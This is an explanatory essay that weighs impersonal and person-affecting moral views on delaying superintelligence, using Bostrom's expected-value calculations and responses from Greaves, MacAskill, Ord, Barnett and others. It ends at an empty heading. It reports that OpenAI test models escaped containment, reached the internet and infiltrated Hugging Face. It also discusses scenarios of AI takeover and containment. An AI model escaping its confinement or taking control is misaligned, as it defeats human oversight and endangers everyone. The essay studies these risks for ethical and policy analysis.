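# Person-affecting and impersonal views on delaying superintelligence

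## Two ways to judge a delay of superintelligence

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built it, though several leading AI companies openly aim to. Its advocates expect it to cure diseases and perhaps to halt ageing. Many researchers and some of those companies' leaders think it could also kill everyone. If extra time would make the technology safer, that is a reason to wait. But about 62 million people die every year, and if superintelligence could save them, people would die because of the delay.

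How long the world should wait to build superintelligence depends partly on facts, such as how quickly safety research reduces the danger, and partly on whose losses count. Some moral views count the loss of everyone who might ever have lived. Others count only losses to particular people, which in this debate usually means people alive today.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out what follows from each assumption. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that someone who counts all possible future lives should accept an enormous delay for a small gain in safety. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counted only existing people and concluded that they should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe to get superintelligence sooner. The papers answer different questions, so they do not contradict each other. In a preface to the forum version of the 2026 paper,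 Bostrom explained that he had planned to analyze the wider view as well but dropped it for length. He also warned that finding the best timeline all things considered would require factors he had left out.

### What a delay could be

A delay is any deliberate postponement of launch, and launch means putting a superintelligence into full use. There may be no single launch day, only a long series of advances and deployments. Bostrom acknowledges this but treats launch as a single event because that makes the trade-off easier to see.

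Companies can slow development by leaving longer gaps between models or by moving staff and computing power from building systems to securing them. Governments can impose a moratorium, which stops the work until a set date or until a condition is met. A developer can also finish a superintelligence and hold it back while people study it.

About as many people would die of diseases such as cancer during a five-year delay whether it came before or after the system was built. The safety benefit may differ a good deal, because researchers can study only weaker predecessors until the system exists. After that, they can run it under controlled conditions and look for faults directly. For many of the cases he models, Bostrom therefore favors fast development followed by a short pause before release.

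That plan assumes that a developer can keep a finished superintelligence contained. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that models it was testing, which fell well short of superintelligence, had broken out of their confined environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026).

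### Who is asking for one

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI risk researchers who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, make the most sweeping proposal. They think doom is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's understanding. They want nations to enforce a global treaty, with no end date, that bans advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. But Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence to be built after a very long wait, perhaps once genetically engineered geniuses can manage the transition.

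The Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, launched a milder demand in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that the work can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists among the first signatories Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The statement has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures.

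The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, denies that this is a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense" and describes it as a simple requirement of adequate safety measures (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). He has a point about the intention, but nobody yet knows how to meet the requirement, so for now it works as a moratorium of unknown length. Several signatories in the same release want narrower AI tools for curing disease to go ahead in the meantime, which affects how much people would lose by waiting.

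On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking for an order barring further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own leaders on the danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

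Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits' complaint names five practices as unlawful, including the development of superintelligence. No court had ruled on the claims by November 13. In separate lawsuits, eight states want to keep OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

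Company leaders have asked for slower progress too. In September 2026 Amodei urged AI firms to improve their models more slowly, but warned that not building the technology at all "deprives humanity of benefits". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX quickly agreed. President Trump disagreed. In The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, he blames "very negative forces" for raising fears of things he says will not happen, and says he wants to keep the American lead over China.

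OpenAI had already slowed its own training. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that an upcoming model might cross the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reported another pause in late September. According to Claims Journal, a spokesman said the company would resume training its most capable models only with additional safeguards.

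None of these proposals specifies a number of years. Most would have the delay last until a condition is met. Judging whether such a delay is worthwhile requires a way to weigh a lower risk of disaster against the losses that accumulate in the meantime.

### What counts as a loss

Nobody knows how a launch would turn out, so the arguments are based on expected value. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1% chance of losing 1,000 lives has the same expected value as a certain loss of 10 lives. The most important probability here is the catastrophe probability, *p*, which is the chance that launching superintelligence at a given date kills everyone. Delay makes launch safer if it lowers *p*.

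Existential catastrophe includes both human extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. People would go on living under such a regime, so counting deaths doesn't capture the loss. The simplest timing models treat the catastrophe as everyone's death. This makes the calculations manageable but leaves out such cases.

An impersonal view ranks outcomes by the value they contain, regardless of who exists in them. The main example in this debate is total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being over everyone who ever lives. Suppose a woman would have lived happily in the year 3000, but humanity goes extinct this century and she never exists. A total utilitarian counts her missing life as a loss, even though nobody suffers it. Bostrom observes that non-utilitarian views that value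 friendship, character or beauty imply a similar verdict, provided they add up the good across people and do not discount the future too heavily.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. A woman who would have lived in the year 3000 is not worse off for never existing, because there is no such woman. In this debate, the people who count are usually those alive now. The version that Bostrom discussed in 2003 also covers people who will come to exist. Including them makes less difference than one might expect, because a big decision changes which sperm meets which egg. Each course of action therefore leads to a different set of future people, and hardly any of them are better or worse off because of the decision. The view can give a stranger's death the same weight as one's own, so it is not a form of selfishness.

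| View | Lost through extinction | Lost through a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism (impersonal) | The remaining lives of everyone alive, and the well-being of everyone who would have lived later | The lives that superintelligence would have saved that year, and about a year's worth of a vast future civilization's well-being |
| Person-affecting, counting people alive now | The remaining lives of everyone alive, including any extra years that superintelligence would have given them | The remaining lives of those who die that year and whom superintelligence would have saved, and a year of better life for everyone else |

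Both views see harm in delay and in extinction. A total utilitarian objects strongly to delay because it postpones an enormous civilization, but extinction would lose every year of that civilization. Someone with a person-affecting view objects strongly to extinction because it would kill everyone alive. But this view doesn't add the immense loss of later generations, so the deaths during a delay are large enough to matter in the comparison.

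### The price of one percentage point

A simple sum brings out the size of the difference. Bostrom gives the number of deaths from disease, ageing and other causes as 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. The world's population is about 8.2 billion, so one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. Suppose that only the deaths of living people count, and that superintelligence would at once prevent every death. Then the longest delay worth accepting to remove that one point is

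0.01 × 8.2 billion ÷ 62 million per year ≈ 1.3 years,

or about 16 months. Put the other way round, a year's postponement pays for itself in lives if it lowers the catastrophe probability by roughly three-quarters of a percentage point.

Assuming that superintelligence would prevent every death favors the case for speed. If it prevented only half of all deaths, at least for some time, the same percentage point would justify about 2.6 years of delay. Narrow medical AI would also justify a longer delay if it lowered the death rate during the wait.

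The calculation also assumes that this one percentage point is the entire risk. If waiting instead cuts the probability of catastrophe from 50% to 49%, the people whom an early launch was meant to save would have had about a 50% chance of dying in the catastrophe anyway, so they lose less from a delay. The one-point reduction is then again worth about 2.6 years of delay. If the risk starts at 20%, it is worth about 1.6 years.

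The comparison also counts deaths rather than years of life. Most people who die in a given year are old, whereas extinction would also kill children, who have far more years to lose at present lifespans. Counting years would therefore lengthen the acceptable delay. But if superintelligence ended ageing, an 80-year-old whom it saved could expect to live as many more years as a child, and counting deaths would be about right.

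Bostrom estimated that, for a total utilitarian, the same percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and even a long delay uses up very little of that time. That is more than seven million times the person-affecting figure. Adjustments like those above, which double or halve a number, are far too small to close the difference.

Each figure is the longest delay worth accepting for a one-point reduction in the probability of catastrophe, not a recommended delay. Whether to wait also depends on how much each year of waiting reduces that probability. If waiting didn't reduce it at all, neither view would give a reason to wait. If each year reduced it by five percentage points, both views would favor waiting, at least at first, because the expected saving of 410 million lives would far exceed the 62 million deaths during that year.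 The views differ when safety improves slowly. If each year reduced the probability by only a tenth of a point, a year's delay would save 8.2 million expected lives, but 62 million people would die in the meantime. The simple person-affecting count would then oppose waiting, while a total utilitarian would still strongly favor it.

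## The total utilitarian case for long delays

*Astronomical Waste* begins by estimating how many people a much larger civilization could support. Most starlight now goes into empty space, and people with advanced technology could live on that energy. To a total utilitarian, each year without such a civilization is therefore a loss. Bostrom estimated the size of that loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

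The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars, or ten trillion. Suppose that about 10¹⁰ people, slightly more than the present world population, could live around an average star. Then the whole region could hold

10¹³ stars × 10¹⁰ people per star = 10²³ people at any one time.

If each person lives for about a century, every century of delay means about 10²³ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion per second.

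Bostrom's larger estimate includes simulated people, whose minds would run on computers. A star could power about 10⁴² computer operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. One star could therefore run 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. Nobody has built anything like the machines this would take, and philosophers disagree about whether a simulated brain would have experiences at all. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Even the smaller estimate makes faster settlement look like the best cause in the world, because bringing settlement forward by one second would add ten trillion lives.

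### Why safety comes before speed

A count of lives lost per second leaves out how many seconds remain. Suppose that the future lasts for just one billion years, which is ten million centuries. At 10²³ lives per century, the supercluster would support 10³⁰ lives in all. A decade's delay would cost 10²² of them. One percentage point of extinction risk costs 1% of the total, or 10²⁸ lives in expectation. Removing that point is therefore worth a delay of

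10²⁸ lives ÷ 10²² lives per decade = 1 million decades = 10 million years.

Bostrom gives only the result, "over 10 million years", which fits a future somewhat longer than a billion years.

The size of the population cancels out. With 10³⁸ simulated people in place of 10²³ biological ones, both the cost of delay and the cost of extinction grow by the same factor. What remains is

longest acceptable delay ≈ cut in extinction risk × length of the future.

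This holds when the risk starts low. A higher starting risk lengthens the acceptable delay, as it does when only living people count.

Bostrom thought people could realistically affect the date of settlement by years or decades. Under the formula, cutting risk by only a millionth of a percentage point would justify a ten-year delay. He concluded that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians.

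Delay loses some attainable value, because stars burn out and cosmic expansion carries galaxies permanently out of reach. An Effective Altruism Forum entry on Bostrom's argument, following the AI researcher Paul Christiano, estimates that these processes probably destroy no more than about one part in 10 billion of that value each year, since the universe is about 10 billion years old. At that rate, a decade of delay loses about a billionth of the value, whereas a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade loses a thousandth in expectation, which is a million times more.

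In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws humanity's future as a curve of value over time, with the area under the curve representing total value. Delay removes a strip a few years wide, while extinction removes everything that would have followed. A longer future therefore increases the loss from extinction but not the loss from delay.

Delay may not shorten civilization's future at all. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord argues that this depends on what eventually ends civilization. If the cause is the sun or the stars burning out, the date is fixed, and a year's delay loses a year. But if humanity ends through its own inventions or by using up its resources, postponing all progress by a year also postpones the end. Delaying AI alone is different, because other dangerous technologies would keep advancing.

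### Strong longtermism

Bostrom returned to the subject in 2013 and argued that even an extremely small cut in extinction risk has very high expected value. He also recommended maxipok, a rule of thumb to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the broader view that the most important feature of our actions today is their impact on the far future, from roughly a century onward. More exactly, in the most important decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

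Their most cautious estimate is 10¹⁴ future people, which assumes humanity stays on Earth, with 10 billion lives per century for a million years. Even on that estimate, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save a million lives in expectation. On their main estimate of 10²⁴ future people, the same cut would save ten quadrillion.

They compare this with mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000. They think a billion dollars of careful spending on AI safety would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points. On the cautious estimate, each $100 of that spending would do as much good as saving 100 lives, while $100 spent on nets saves 0.025 lives. They admit that no hard evidence supports the AI figures.

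Their case concerns how to spend money or choose a career, and it doesn't apply straightforwardly to a long delay. In their main comparison, they count only far-future gains available without net harm in the near future. When they argue from what is best to what people ought to do, they assume that the sacrifice is comparatively minor and that the action violates no serious moral constraint. Funding safety research instead of mosquito nets fits this description, but holding back a technology that might save 62 million people a year is a far larger sacrifice.

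In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the general principle that the best option becomes a duty when the stakes are high. Someone could therefore agree that a safer, later launch would be much better but deny that anyone has a duty to bring it about at such a sacrifice.

### What the ten million years depend on

Bostrom's conclusion depends on four main assumptions: value adds up across people, later value counts in full, the cut in risk is real and lasting, and the future is good on average. His figure also assumes a long future in which value does not keep growing until the end. Some of these assumptions matter much more than others. The table applies the same reasoning to different futures, again with a low starting risk.

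| What the future is like | Longest delay worth accepting for one percentage point |
|---|---|
| Steady value for a billion years | 10 million years |
| Steady value on Earth alone for a million years | 10,000 years |
| A 0.1% yearly extinction risk that never goes away | 10 years |
| Steady value, with later value discounted by 1% a year | 1 year |
| Value that grows by 2% a year until a fixed end date | 6 months |

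Doubts about space travel make little practical difference, since 10,000 years is still far longer than any wait people could plan for. Discounting matters much more. At 1% a year, an endless stream of value is worth only as much as 100 undiscounted years, and 1% of that is one year. Bostrom says the conclusion survives some discounting, but a ten-year wait to reduce risk by one percentage point is justified only if the rate is below about 0.1% a year. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest rate defeats their argument.

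Ord accepts discounting money, because money earns interest and richer people gain less from each dollar. He sees no such reason to discount well-being. People may be impatient for their own treats, but experiments have found them roughly indifferent to when somebody else receives a benefit. Most moral philosophers agree with Ord. Economists are more divided. In a survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% of experts on discounting endorsed a zero discount rate for well-being.

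Extinction is permanent, but surviving the launch of superintelligence secures a long future only if later dangers are small. If a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% remained, humanity could expect about 1,000 more years, however safe the launch was. Bostrom's figure requires the yearly risk to fall to about one in a billion and stay there, which is a demanding assumption. If waiting doesn't reduce the risk from superintelligence at all, delay isn't justified, however long the future might be.

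Growth has a similar effect to discounting. If value grows exponentially until the end, a delay loses the most valuable years. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* treats this case as possible but unlikely over the very long run. Growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years would multiply value by about 10⁸⁶, and it is hard to imagine any finite number of stars supporting that increase.

Bostrom's argument needs only some significant part of value to keep adding up as the population grows. A more radical view puts a ceiling on total value. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy people and suggests that, if we could have it for certain, no better future would be worth a 99.9% risk of extinction. If such a world would come close to the ceiling, settling other galaxies would add little value. But extinction would still forfeit the utopia, while a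 delay would lose little value as long as the utopia came eventually. The argument for safety fails only if humanity has already almost reached the ceiling.

Other philosophers deny that many small benefits to separate people can outweigh a grave harm to one person. This is a more serious objection to long delays, because a safer launch gives each possible future person only a minute chance of a benefit, whereas each person who dies during the delay suffers a grave harm. Greaves and MacAskill answer that the same reasoning would excuse people from voting, or from fighting in the Second World War, since one person's contribution gives each beneficiary very little. Heikkiken replies that they have not shown such views to be clearly mistaken. The examples also differ from a delay because, as Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge, none of them involves giving up a chance to save many identified people.

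If future lives would on average be worse than nothing, total utilitarianism implies that extinction would be better than survival. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that this could follow if there is a limit to how good outcomes can be but no limit to how bad they can be, because even a minuscule chance of a galaxy-wide hell would then outweigh every good outcome. Greaves and MacAskill think that work on AI would still be worthwhile. Superintelligence could determine the character of a vast civilization whether or not humans survive, and people could still try to make that civilization less bad.

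### Dangers during the wait

For a total utilitarian, a year's delay loses about a billionth of the future through lost time alone. The chance that something else destroys humanity before the launch matters much more. If this background extinction risk is *d* per year and a successful launch would end it, launching now secures the future with probability 1 − *p*. Waiting a year secures it with probability (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*′), where *p* and *p*′ are the probabilities of catastrophe from launching now and a year from now.

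Suppose a year of safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 19.9%. If *d*, the yearly risk from other dangers, is 0.02%, waiting raises the chance of a good future from 80% to 80.08%. If *d* is 0.2%, waiting lowers it to 79.94%, and a total utilitarian should launch immediately. So total utilitarianism, which tolerates a delay of millions of years, can also favor an early launch when safety improves more slowly than other dangers accumulate.

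Natural dangers are too small to have this effect. Greaves and MacAskill cite a 1 in 150 million chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometers wide will hit Earth in the next century. For a pandemic that kills everyone, the estimates they cite range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50 per century, or at most about 0.02% a year. Other human-made threats, including nuclear war, add to that. In his essay for Forethought, Ord notes that progress seems to be creating larger risks than the natural ones it could remove.

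The case for haste also assumes that superintelligence would remove these dangers. If some would remain, an earlier launch offers less protection. Governments could reduce others more cheaply during the wait, for instance by preparing for pandemics.

A delay could also make the future worse without ending it. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world government that cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but locks in authoritarian control, which makes the future 5% less valuable. Under maxipok, this government is the better choice, even though it lowers the expected value of the future from 99% to 95% of what a safe, free civilization would achieve. A moratorium that needed permanent policing on that scale could also lower the expected value of the future, even if it reduced the risk of extinction.

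But according to the paper, postponing advanced AI could also improve the future. People would have more time to deliberate before anyone settles, perhaps permanently, who holds power, what rights digital minds have and who owns the resources of space. Suppose a delay cut the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 19% and made the surviving future 2% better. The lower risk would add one percentage point of expected value, while the improvement would add about 1.6, a larger gain that maxipok leaves out.

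### If AI replaced humanity

A superintelligence that killed everyone might go on to settle the galaxies itself, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilization behind. In 2025 Matthew Barnett, who favors faster AI development, argued that this difference undermines the usual utilitarian case for delay. Total utilitarians are not supposed to care what species someone belongs to or what their mind is made of. If the AIs that replaced humanity had well-being, their lives would count, and much of the astronomical value of the future might survive. Barnett concludes that people who treat an AI takeover as a near-total loss are relying on a non-utilitarian preference for the human species.

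Barnett agrees that the deaths of everyone alive would be terrible. He also accepts that a utilitarian could defend delay by arguing that the AIs would lack consciousness or create immense suffering. But he objects that advocates of delay seldom make that argument, and that many of them hold theories of mind on which advanced AIs would probably be conscious.

Greaves and MacAskill support part of this picture. They expect that an AI that took over would have reasons to build a large civilization, perhaps with a workforce of AIs whose welfare matters. They conclude that it is important to influence how well those lives go.

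Barnett's objection works only if an AI civilization would be, in expectation, almost exactly as good as a human-led one, or better. If it would be worth 90% as much, human extinction would lose only a tenth of the value, but reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would still justify a delay of a million years. If it would be worth 99.99% as much, the same reduction would justify a delay of 1,000 years. Barnett does say that an AI civilization could as easily turn out better as worse.

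Several critics denied this symmetry. They argued that human values are the only guide people have to what is worth creating, and that an AI with different goals would probably fill the universe with things that have little value by that guide. Nate Soares expects an AI takeover to leave little or no conscious experience. Barnett replied that developers train AIs on human data, so the AIs' values need not be so alien, and that future humans won't share all of our values either. The critics thought that shared genes and culture would keep future humans' values much closer to ours than an AI's would be.

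Another critic argued that an AI that seized power violently would probably be one of the less worthy successors, and that a careful society could design a better one. This is a stronger answer, since it gives no special weight to the human species. It also fits with how little value is lost by waiting. A ten-year delay for study would be worthwhile if it raised the expected value of the future by more than about one part in a hundred million.

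Barnett doubts that people would use the time so well. They might spend it binding AIs more tightly to human interests, which could entrench human dominance and make the future worse by an impartial standard. With so little evidence either way, he prefers to set the far future aside and judge by the effects on people alive now. Many people would find that sensible, but it departs from total utilitarianism, which requires acting on a best estimate of the far future, however uncertain.

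Some critics said they simply value the survival of humanity. Others argued that living people want humanity to continue, whereas AIs that don't exist yet want nothing. These may be good reasons for delay, but critics who rely on them concede much of Barnett's point, because the reasons don't come from total utilitarianism.

### How little the living count

Barnett has a separate objection that doesn't depend on what AIs would be like. He rejects any moral framework in which the 8.2 billion people now alive count for almost nothing because 10²³ people could exist.

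Total utilitarians can reply that they don't discount anyone, since a death today counts for exactly as much as it would if humanity had no future. But that death can hardly ever change the decision about whether to delay. In Bostrom's supercluster scenario, cutting existential risk by over a millionth of a percentage point would justify a ten-year delay in which about 620 million people died. Assuming a smaller future makes little difference. Even if only 10¹⁴ people are still to come, a cut of a hundredth of a percentage point would be more than enough to justify the same delay.

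Trades like these also worry people who don't dispute the size of the future. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving 1,000 people for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has 1,000 times the expected value, but it almost certainly saves nobody. They consider this worry one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They also see a problem with refusing such gambles, since anyone who does must at some point turn down an enormously larger benefit because its probability is very slightly lower.

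The worry is a weak objection to a delay that lowers the probability of catastrophe by whole percentage points, since people wear seat belts to avoid much smaller risks. It applies to the long delays that total utilitarianism also recommends for minute gains in safety.

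## What person-affecting views say about extinction and delay

Many people who object to these trades doubt that anything is lost when a possible person never exists. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up their view in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On this view, a couple who decide not to have a happy child deprive nobody, whereas neglecting a child they already have makes someone worse off.

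Extinction could still be among the worst things imaginable on this view, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Ethics of existential risk* points out, but the view gives no special weight to losing everybody. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills 100%. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends human history. Narveson's view implies the opposite, because today the first war would kill about 8.1 billion people and the second would kill 82 million more.

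### Happy lives and miserable lives

Most people think a couple have a strong reason not to conceive a child if they know the child would live briefly and in constant pain. Yet most people also think that a child's likely happiness gives a couple no comparable reason to conceive. Philosophers call this pair of judgments the asymmetry.

One explanation is that a miserable child has something to complain about, whereas a happy child who never exists has no complaint. But a happy child who does exist has something to be glad about, and it is hard to see why the possible complaint should count in advance when the possible gladness doesn't. Philosophers have argued about this for half a century without agreeing.

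According to *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, many defenders of the asymmetry see an important difference between starting a life and continuing one. The asymmetry applies only to starting lives, so they can hold that a girl who dies at ten loses decades of life while a girl who never exists loses nothing. Someone who agrees with Epicurus that death doesn't harm the person who dies can't make this distinction, but also has little reason to object to a painless extinction or to the deaths during a delay.

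Under a strict version of the asymmetry, the misery of new people counts but their happiness doesn't, so a successful launch of superintelligence could be worse than extinction if it led to a very large future. Suppose 10²³ people lived across the Virgo Supercluster and only one in a billion had a life worse than nothing. That would still be 10¹⁴ miserable people, about 12,000 times the present world population. A reader of Gregory Lewis's 2018 post on extinction risk, discussed below, noted that such views are very close to the view that only preventing suffering matters. Another replied that people who hold them should then want extinction to become more likely, unless they expect humanity to relieve more suffering than it causes, for instance among wild animals. In softer versions, happy new lives can offset miserable ones but add no value beyond that, so a mostly happy future counts as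 neutral.

Bostrom's 2026 paper avoids the problem because it counts only existing people.

### A delay changes who is born

The non-identity problem, Parfit's most famous challenge to person-affecting views, is that a choice can seem worse even though it is worse for nobody. In his example, a 14-year-old girl decides to have a baby and gives her child a poor start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm, and given that child a better start. Most people think she should have waited. But her decision did not make her actual child worse off, because that child would never have existed if she had waited.

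Large social changes change who is born across whole populations. Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. Superintelligence would probably disrupt daily life at least as much. Soon after a launch, almost every new baby would therefore be someone who would not have existed under a delay.

Suppose the choice is between launching superintelligence in 2027 and in 2047. At present rates, 1.24 billion people, or about 15% of everyone now alive, would die during the wait, and about 2.6 billion would be born. Person-affecting views differ over which of these people count.

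| Who counts | People with something to lose if a 2047 launch kills everyone |
|---|---|
| People alive now | About 7 billion, the survivors of today's population |
| People who will exist whatever we decide | About 7.1 billion, since babies already on the way also count |
| People who will actually exist | About 9.6 billion, including those born during the wait |

If only people alive now count, and superintelligence would prevent every death, a 20-year delay saves lives when

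0.85 × (1 − *p*′) > 1 − *p*,

where *p* is the catastrophe probability in 2027 and *p*′ is the probability in 2047. The delay must cut the risk from 20% to under 6%, or from 50% to about 41%. If the risk starts below 15%, even eliminating it would not be enough.

This version gives odd results over time. Someone born in 2032 doesn't count in a plan made today but counts fully when the launch decision comes in 2047. By then the population will be younger than the survivors of today's population, and younger people lose less by waiting. So people who planned a 2047 launch for their own benefit might find that their successors have good reason to delay it. Bostrom raises a similar possibility in a footnote, in which each new group of decision-makers has its own reasons to delay and the launch never happens. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more about it under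 a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion.

If the best plan this year is to wait three years, the best remaining wait next year will be shorter, provided safety research has lowered the risk in the meantime. A reader of his paper argued that it would still be three years, because the model's calculation always covers whoever is alive at the time.

Some person-affecting views count future people who will exist whatever we decide. On such a view, planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer is wrong if it doesn't affect who is born, because the bomb would kill people who were going to exist anyway. But launching superintelligence would affect nearly every later conception, so the only people this view adds to the current population are those already in the womb, perhaps 100 million. Bostrom also made an exception for fetuses and fertilized eggs in 2003.

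One suggested fix is to count places in a population instead of particular people, so that whoever is born in 2040 counts as "the next generation" on either path. The bomb then still counts as wrong, but this fix gives up the idea that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, which was the main attraction of the person-affecting view.

If everyone who will actually exist counts, those born during the wait matter too. This gives today's planners more reason to make a 2047 launch safe, because each percentage point of risk would then count as 96 million expected deaths instead of 70 million. But it doesn't give them a reason to launch in 2027. A 15-year-old killed by a failed launch in 2047 could object to the reckless launch but not to the delay, because she would never have existed without it.

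This version is also hard to use for making a choice, because whether delay is objectionable depends on whether it happens. Suppose 1% of those born during the wait, or 26 million people, would have miserable lives. Their misery counts against waiting if the world waits, but not if it launches superintelligence in 2027, because then they never exist.

So under all three versions, the choice between launching now and waiting depends almost entirely on the interests of people already alive. Bostrom's decision to count only them is a reasonable simplification of these views, though it leaves out the miserable future lives that an asymmetric view would count.

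### Old age or catastrophe

Near the end of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom asked what a person-affecting utilitarian should do. He first supposed that nobody alive would live long enough to benefit much from the settlement of space. Sudden extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive at the time, or 240 billion years in all. That would be an enormous disaster, but he placed it in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be one very important cause among several.

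He then argued that this supposition was too confident. Technology might halt ageing within a few decades, and forecasters have such a poor record that nobody should put the chance below about 1%. A 1% chance of a billion years of experience is worth ten million years in expectation, 250,000 times the 40 years that people would otherwise have.

So much extra life might not be worth so much to the person living it. Bostrom observed that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people with far less money. But he thought advanced technology might make better uses of wealth possible, such as expanding people's minds, and he saw no clear reason why the benefits must diminish.

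Unlike a total utilitarian, a person-affecting utilitarian cares whether the people who enjoy a great future are people alive now. She must weigh the risk that they die of old age first against the risk that they die in a catastrophe. Bostrom concluded that this should lead her to emphasize speed.

On a person-affecting view, once the extra life people could gain from superintelligence is far longer than an ordinary life, its exact length no longer affects the choice of launch date. Whether people could gain a thousand years or a billion, the choice depends on their chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well. The possible gains are therefore astronomical on this view too, but they don't justify astronomically long delays, because people would keep dying during the wait.

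Bostrom returned to the contrast in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to part of the book, summarizes his argument that faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad from an impersonal perspective, partly because machine intelligence would arrive sooner. From a person-affecting perspective, faster progress is better, because people alive now may die within a century and advanced technology might save them.

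The guide qualifies this: as soon as people have even a modest chance of greatly extended lives by other means, they should fear existential risk again, because they would have more to lose in a catastrophe and fewer of them would die while waiting. Bostrom seems to agree. In the discussion of his 2026 paper, he wrote that if people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting perspective would favor a much slower and more cautious pace.

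### The value of safety without delay

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated what it would cost to save a year of life for people already alive by reducing extinction risk. The estimate was meant to test some people's assumption that reducing this risk was worthwhile only if future generations counted. The world then had 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If they all died the next day, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total.

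Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, or one in 10,000 each year. He also assumed that spending $1 billion would cut one year's risk by one hundredth, or one in a million. On those figures, the money would save about 250,000 years of life in expectation, at roughly $4,000 each. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, he arrived at an average of $9,200 per year of life, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

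That is worse value than the best global health programs but better than much of what rich countries spend on healthcare. Lewis warned that small changes in the statistical assumptions could double or halve the result. The guesses about the size of the risk, and how cheaply anyone can reduce it, matter far more. One reader supposed that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years and that $1 billion would cut that chance to 9.9%. That would save eight million lives in expectation, at $125 each, compared with $3,000 to $7,000 or more per life saved with mosquito nets. Another reader thought Lewis had understated the case, because most work against extinction also helps prevent much more likely disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of people.

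None of these estimates includes the harm from a delay. They show that someone who cares only about living people has good reason to fund safety research, evaluation and security. Such a person would begin to have reservations if this work delayed superintelligence, because people would die in the meantime.

Person-affecting views also do not commit anyone to accelerationism, the position that AI development should go faster, or at least not be slowed. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's 2026 paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead*, he mentions that he is 58 and wonders about his prospects of reaching 65 before AI kills him, which is a person-affecting worry. If an early launch would probably kill him and waiting would make a launch much safer, a view that counts only living people favors waiting.

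### What living people want for others

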